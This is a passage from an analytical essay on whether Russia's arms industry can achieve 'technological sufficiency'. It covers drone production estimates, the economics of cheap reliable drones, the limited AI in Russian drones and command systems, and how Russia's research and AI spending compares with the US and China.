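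Boulègue likewise sees clear limits to how far Russia's remaining partners can replace high-quality Western parts. He thinks that if sanctions tightened, the technological gap with the West and China could become too great to close. Facon expects slow degradation rather than collapse. CSIS's *Rebuilding to Reconquer* puts more emphasis on production volume, and predicts that Russia will keep producing selected weapons at a high rate despite its shortages.

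Connolly expects Russia's arms industry to depend less on any single country in 2030 than it did in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with his evidence. He warns that a policy change in India or the United Arab Emirates could disrupt the industry, but if four fifths of its foreign parts pass through China, a policy change there would matter far more.

### How many Gerans Russia makes

The best evidence that Russia has enough chips, machine tools and skilled workers is the number of drones it builds, but estimates vary widely. Connolly cites an Estonian assessment that Russia could have been making up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025. In January 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia could build about 500 a day, or roughly 15,000 a month, and aimed to reach 1,000 a day. Connolly called these figures extraordinary and thought it unclear whether they referred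 to peak capacity, included decoys or reflected political messaging.

Later figures support his caution. In October 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence put Russian output at 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). Katola reported in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) that Russia's order for the year exceeded 100,000 drones. Both figures may include drones other than Gerans, but the monthly rate is still a third below the one Zelensky gave nine months earlier.

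Leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, suggest a still lower figure. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they concern a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year. That could raise the output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. If both numbers refer to the same production, the starting level is about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month, close to the Estonian figure.

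Figures for the newer jet-powered drones also conflict. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts output at 2,000 a month. Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026) reports that Ukraine's prime minister gave that figure for November 2026. Both can be right only if Russia had stockpiled several thousand.

Estimates of this kind are uncertain, and Krpec, Chovančík and Ilavská (2026) use the Russian arms industry to examine whether open-source information can yield reliable strategic intelligence in wartime. But even the Estonian figure comes to more than 30,000 drones a year, so the dispute is only about the scale of mass production.

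### When more drones beat better drones

Connolly writes that a 1,001st drone at 80 per cent reliability can be worth more than a 100th at 99 per cent. He is comparing marginal value, the value of one more drone, and on reliability alone the 100th is worth more, because it adds 0.99 working drones while the 1,001st adds 0.8. The claim is true of fleet totals, since 1,001 drones at 80 per cent would yield about 801 that work and 100 at 99 per cent would yield 99.

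A price difference can reverse the result. Since 0.99 ÷ 0.80 is about 1.24, the cheaper drone gives more for the money once the better one costs over 24 per cent more.

Another possibility is that the defences become saturated. Suppose they can stop *c* working drones in one night and no more. If Russia launches *N* drones with reliability *r*, the number that get through is:

max(0, *rN* − *c*)

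If *c* is 500, the defenders would stop all 99 working drones in the small fleet, so its 100th drone adds nothing. Against the large fleet, they have already reached their limit, so the 1,001st drone adds 0.8. On these assumptions, Connolly's remark holds whenever the defences can stop more than about 99 working drones but fewer than about 800.

It fails if the defenders stop a fixed share of incoming drones. The Irish Times' *Russia made drone production a supreme priority. Now it swarms the skies* (2025) counted more than 34,000 attack drones and decoys launched in 2025 by mid-September, nearly nine times as many as in the same period of 2024. Ukraine said it had downed 88 per cent of them. At that rate, an extra drone adds an average of 0.096 hits if 80 per cent reliable and 0.119 if 99 per cent reliable.

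The average does not show a general collapse in Ukraine's defences, but local defences may have run out of ammunition on some nights. A drone that Ukraine shoots down can also use up an interceptor that costs far more than the drone. Katola reports that Ukrainian military intelligence sees the large Russian order as a bet on exhausting air defences in this way. Cheap interceptors would make this strategy less likely to work, and Connolly acknowledges that they could change the balance by 2030. Russian engineers have also improved the drones, fitting jet engines so that Gerans could outrun interceptors and upgrading the antennas as Ukrainian jamming improved.

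### What sufficiency means for AI

Simple guidance does not need the best chips. A cheap processor can compare a camera image with a stored picture or keep a chosen target in the centre of the frame. Some of this capability comes ready-made. One Chinese camera that Gerans have carried includes infrared vision, a laser rangefinder and built-in computer vision. Russia may need only technological sufficiency for such functions.

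The limit Connolly expects on sensor fusion and advanced seekers is plausible for engineering reasons he does not spell out. Fusion software has to allow for the delay and error of each sensor. If a factory fits whichever camera or receiver it can get, its engineers must retune the software after each change or accept worse results. Counterfeit parts make this harder because they may not perform as labelled. A missile seeker also has to work at high speed, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

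The Geran's development suggests that Russia may be able to advance further with cheap drones. In 2022 the Geran flew a fixed route to fixed coordinates. By early 2026, according to CSIS, all series carried Chinese radios that passed data from drone to drone, and operators could watch live video and redirect a Geran in flight. These links bring it closer to the networked force of Connolly's "transformation" than his emphasis on cheap mass would suggest, although the Geran is only one family of weapons and relies on Chinese parts. When the old airframe proved too weak for jet speeds, Russia introduced two new ones in 2026. Crude software is also more useful with a human operator, who can watch the video and correct errors that a missile seeker would have to avoid by itself.

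## How far the limits hold: the US, China and Russia's AI-equipped drones

The shortages Connolly describes limit frontier AI more than the AI aboard drones. Frontier AI needs vast computing power, a lot of capital and many researchers. The AI aboard a drone is usually a small model that does one task, such as finding a vehicle in a camera image, and it can run on a computer smaller than a bank card. Its developers need cheap chips, battlefield footage to train it on and a quick way to revise it when it fails. Russia could therefore be far behind the United States and China in frontier AI and still build effective AI-equipped drones.

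### Frontier AI

Russia spent 0.97 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2024, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026). The figure comes from HSE University's yearbook *Science and Technology Indicators in the Russian Federation* by Gokhberg, Streltsova and colleagues (2026). The share was already 0.96 per cent in 2023, as HSE University's *Рост затрат на науку в России* (2024) shows, although both www1.ru and UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Science Funding Drops Below 1% of GDP, Falling Behind Globally* present the 2024 figure as a fall below 1 per cent.

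Russian research spending rose by 4.5 per cent after inflation in 2024, according to HSE University's *Источники финансирования российской науки* (2025). Business funding grew by 10.1 per cent and state funding, still the main source, by 1.9 per cent. Putin's decree of May 2024 sets a target for research spending of at least 2 per cent of GDP by 2030, about double the present share.

The United States and China spend far more on R&D than Russia. ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), which uses OECD data, puts 2024 spending at $1.01 trillion for the United States and $1.03 trillion for China at purchasing power parity (PPP). Russia's 1.94 trillion roubles would be worth about $83 billion at the 2019 rate of 23.4 roubles to the dollar that Kofman and Connolly used. That estimate is rough and probably too high, because Russian prices have since risen faster than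 American ones. Even $83 billion is about a twelfth of what either the United States or China spent.

The gap is wider still in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is more than eleven times the $25 billion that Russia spent on all research in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media. The Russian figure is not adjusted for purchasing power, but market exchange rates are the fairer basis here because Russia has to pay at least the world price for advanced chips.

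China shows that strong AI models do not depend on private investment alone. The news site Quartz, citing the Stanford report, puts Chinese private AI investment at $12.4 billion, though this leaves out large sums from government funds. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points. The Next Web (2026) reports that China's output of notable models rose from 15 to 30 in 2025. Russia would find this hard to copy because China has large government funds and a research budget at least twelve times Russia's.

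| Measure | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, share of GDP | 0.97% (2024, www1.ru) | 3.4% (2024, ITIF) | 2.7% (2024, ITIF) |
| Research spending, PPP dollars | – | $1.01 trillion (2024, ITIF) | $1.03 trillion (2024, ITIF) |
| Private AI investment | – | $285.9 billion (2025, Stanford HAI) | $12.4 billion (2025, Quartz) |
| AI computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop (baseline in the 2024 strategy, Bondar) | – | – |
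| Notable AI models released | – | 50 (2025, Quartz) | 30 (2025, Quartz) |
| Chipmaking | Cannot reliably make microcontrollers at scale (2026, Connolly) | – | – |

A dash means there is no reliable or comparable figure. For example, Russia's national AI strategy sets a target of raising yearly corporate investment in AI from 123 billion to 850 billion roubles by 2030, but this covers investment by industries that adopt AI, not private investment in AI companies. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI processors, though Taiwanese factories make many of them, and China has its own AI chips.

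Russia's computing target of 1 exaflop by 2030 is small. If it refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, about a thousand Nvidia H100 processors, launched in 2022, would meet it. Individual American data centres hold many times that number. Some advanced hardware reaches Russia. Bondar cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies, including a drug maker, had supplied Russia with servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other high-performance parts. That hardware could train many small models, but its value is about a thousandth of one year's private AI investment in the United States.

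Connolly makes few of these comparisons. In *Red Star Rising?*, he expects Russia to remain significantly behind the United States and NATO in 2030, "particularly in air power, ISR, and joint integration" (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). He calls China "the world's manufacturing clearing house" and writes that Russia depends more on China than China does on Russia. The figures for research, investment, computing and models are additions to his argument. They fit his view that Russian industry will stay far behind the technological frontier, but he does not think a technological lead decides every war. In a long and intense conflict near Russia's borders, he expects the advantage to shift to the side that can absorb and replace losses.

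### AI in Russian drones

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published two studies by Kateryna Bondar on what Russia has actually built. One is her report on drones, and the other, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the software that commanders use. For both, Bondar drew on official documents, state media and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed, where engineers and volunteers discuss their work. The command study also uses Russian military journals, and the drone study uses interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and a Ukrainian military-intelligence database of parts from recovered weapons. Russian developers may exaggerate their success, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts, so the findings are strongest where physical evidence supports them.

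The Molniya, a simple attack drone made of foam and plywood, is the clearest example of AI in mass use. Volunteers in the "popular OPK" designed it, and the state then paid for mass production. The operator picks a target, and machine vision keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background and cannot tell a tank from a truck. Bondar reports that all the mass-produced versions have basic AI of this kind.

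An early Molniya reportedly cost about $300. The Lancet, a more sophisticated attack drone made by ZALA Aero, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces launched roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

ZALA Aero's AI seems to come from its civilian business. A Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that refines the final approach to a target. Bondar links it to IRRA, software that the company's civilian drones use to find faults at energy sites and map wildfires. The link is based on one interview and a similar name, so it is plausible but uncertain. Ukrainian specialists doubted that a Lancet had steered itself in a filmed attack on a fast sea drone, because the Lancet's flight path looked like a human pilot's.

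Bondar concludes that Russia integrates AI most successfully in companies that serve both civilian and military customers, because these companies have more data and more chances to test their software. This matters for Connolly's argument about the "Kalashnikov economy" because arms production may weaken the companies that supply the best military AI if it draws workers and investment away from civilian industry.

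The V2U is probably the most autonomous Russian drone in combat. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link, so an operator could not have steered them after launch. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI, and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available program that detects objects in images.

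The evidence that V2Us work as a team is weaker. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians and then attacked together. But V2Us still carried modems that summer, so a human operator may have been involved. Bondar suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It is also unclear how many V2Us Russia has built.

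More conventional arms companies have achieved less. Kronshtadt, which makes large drones and relies on government contracts, has promoted swarms since 2021, including a combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had fielded this technology. The company also advertised AI assistance for operators of its Orion reconnaissance drone, but Ukrainian specialists found no advanced onboard computing in the wreckage. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Connolly praised the defence industry's new AI-equipped designs in 2021, but Kronshtadt's record shows that a new design can reveal little about later production.

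### AI in command systems

In command software too, narrow tools work but broad plans have stalled. The Russian military rates its technology on a scale from 1, for basic research, to 9, for systems proven in operation. According to CSIS, it gives image and sound analysis 6 to 9 but text analysis only 1 to 3. Text analysis would help commanders, who spend over 55 per cent of their planning time on documents, but Russia has no certified military tool for it. AI that forecasts how a battle will develop appears mainly in military journals.

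The most successful tool is Glaz/Groza, which links drone crews to artillery. It extracts a target's coordinates from drone footage and calculates how the guns should aim, which has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Units were using it fairly widely by August 2025. Much of this is ordinary automation, not AI. It partly fills the gap between sensors and weapons that Connolly identified in 2021, but it does so for artillery, while Connolly was concerned with missiles fired at moving ships.

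A broader system called Svod is meant to give units a shared picture of the battlefield. The defence ministry announced it in August 2025 and planned field trials for that autumn. An earlier attempt had failed, partly because its data links were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. The ministry has also begun to collect drone footage and strike records in a central database, which developers can use to train AI.

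In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. A lack of money cannot easily explain the gap, because Ukraine receives Western help but has a much smaller economy. CSIS mainly blames poor organisation. Soviet-era research institutes are slow to develop software, several bodies share responsibility for data, and developers still gather requirements through paper questionnaires. More chips would not solve these problems, so the material shortages Connolly describes explain only part of Russia's lag.

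### Do open models and civilian chips loosen the limits?

Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Mistral and Qwen for military use, which spares Russia one of the main costs of AI. Russia also has its own large language models, chiefly GigaChat and YandexGPT, but CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between Russia's big technology companies and the defence ministry.

Connolly writes that China's unwillingness to transfer advanced weapons limits how far it can improve Russian forces. Open-weight models weaken this argument, at least for software. When Chinese developers publish a model, Russian arms makers can download it too, whatever Beijing's policy on weapons, and the developers have already paid for the training. If they stopped publishing, Russia would miss later improvements but keep the models it had, because no government can take back a downloaded copy.

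Chips are different because every drone needs its own. Suppose it costs *F* to adapt a model, the chip and camera cost *c* for each drone, and Russia builds *N* drones. The cost of AI per drone is:

*F*/*N* + *c*

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fixed cost *F* is $2 million and each drone built adds a cost *c* of $200. The cost per drone is then $2,200 for a fleet of 1,000 but only $220 for a fleet of 100,000. A free model lowers *F*, which reduces the cost per drone much less in the large fleet than in the small one. A factory making 100,000 such drones also still needs 100,000 chips, and better software can't make up for a halt in their supply.

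In recovered Russian drones, Bondar identified 705 parts that could support AI. American companies made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the parts. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, and recovered drones are not a random sample of production. The count is therefore a better guide to whose technology Russian designers use than to how many AI-equipped drones Russia has.

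These figures are compatible with the Estonian estimate that about 80 per cent of Russia's foreign parts arrive through China, because Chinese companies resell American chips. Russia therefore depends on both American technology and Chinese trade. Replacing the American chips with Chinese ones would reduce its exposure to US export controls but increase its dependence on China.

Russia might be able to replace foreign processors with its own. Platform-GNS, a Russian toolkit for building image-recognition software, has a version that can prepare models for the domestic Elbrus and NeuroMatrix chips, and its developers distribute it free to defence companies. But software for these chips is of limited use unless Russia can make enough of them, and Connolly's assessment of the country's electronics industry gives reason to doubt that it can. Without foreign processors, the V2U would be harder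 to build than the Molniya, whose simple tracking could probably run on many kinds of chip.

### Scarcity as a reason to build robots

The strongest objection to Connolly's argument is that shortages may push Russia towards military AI. In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Marcinek and Han (2023) describe a growing consensus in Russia that AI and robots could be a cheap way to counter richer rivals. Russia would make its opponents' advanced weapons too expensive to use instead of trying to match them. For example, a $300 drone could draw an interceptor that costs many times more.

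Robots might also make up for a shortage of soldiers. Marcinek and Han find that the Russian military wants machines to replace soldiers more than to assist them, and that its leaders might accept fully autonomous weapons if they became feasible. The labour shortage that Connolly treats as a constraint would then also be an incentive to develop them.

The Molniya supports this view, but an incentive does not give Russia the means to act on it. Marcinek and Han thought that Russia's plans for robots required a major advance in technological sophistication. They expected this to be made harder by sanctions and by weak links between private companies, universities, arms makers and the armed forces. Russia's first armed drone had entered service only in late 2020. Drones also need people to build, repair and usually fly them, which is why the draft aviation strategy forecasts a need for nearly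 a million specialists. Greater autonomy would reduce the demand for pilots but not for technicians.

Connolly's account is also consistent with a cheap drone like the Molniya. He expects Russia to apply what it learned from the Iranian Shahed to decoys, other attack drones and simple ground systems, and he predicts that the armed forces will plan their operations around what factories can reliably deliver. Volunteers built the Molniya from available civilian parts, and the state mass-produced it once it had worked in battle, much as Connolly would expect.

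But this reply could make his argument impossible to disprove, if every success counts as "good enough" and every failure as a limit. His distinction between quantity and quality is also less clear for software than for tanks. Refitting a thousand tanks means repeating the work a thousand times, but engineers can copy a better recognition program onto a thousand drones at almost no cost, provided the chips can run it. Russia might therefore improve a cheap weapon considerably without the new generation of factories that Connolly thinks it lacks.

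### What would count against Connolly

Connolly doubts that Russia can transform its forces by 2030, so large numbers of connected, autonomous systems built mainly from Russian parts would be strong evidence against his view.

No known Russian system meets all of these conditions. Russia launches the Molniya in large numbers, but the drone has little autonomy and relies on commercial components. The V2U appears to be autonomous, but it uses an American processor and may be rare. Glaz/Groza connects drone crews with artillery, but people still choose the targets.

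The requirement for Russian parts may be too strict. If Russia built a large, connected and autonomous force with imported chips, Connolly would have been right about its dependence on foreign suppliers but wrong to expect no transformation by 2030. While the imports lasted, that force would be as dangerous to its opponents as one built with Russian parts.

Analysts could check the wreckage of many different drones for Russian processors in place of Nvidia's. To judge how well Russia is connecting its systems, CSIS suggests watching whether its units make decisions faster and coordinate sensors and weapons more closely in combat, which would be better evidence than official announcements. The Russian government's target of meeting three quarters of domestic drone demand from Russian companies is a poor measure, because drones that Russian companies assemble around American chips could count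 towards it.
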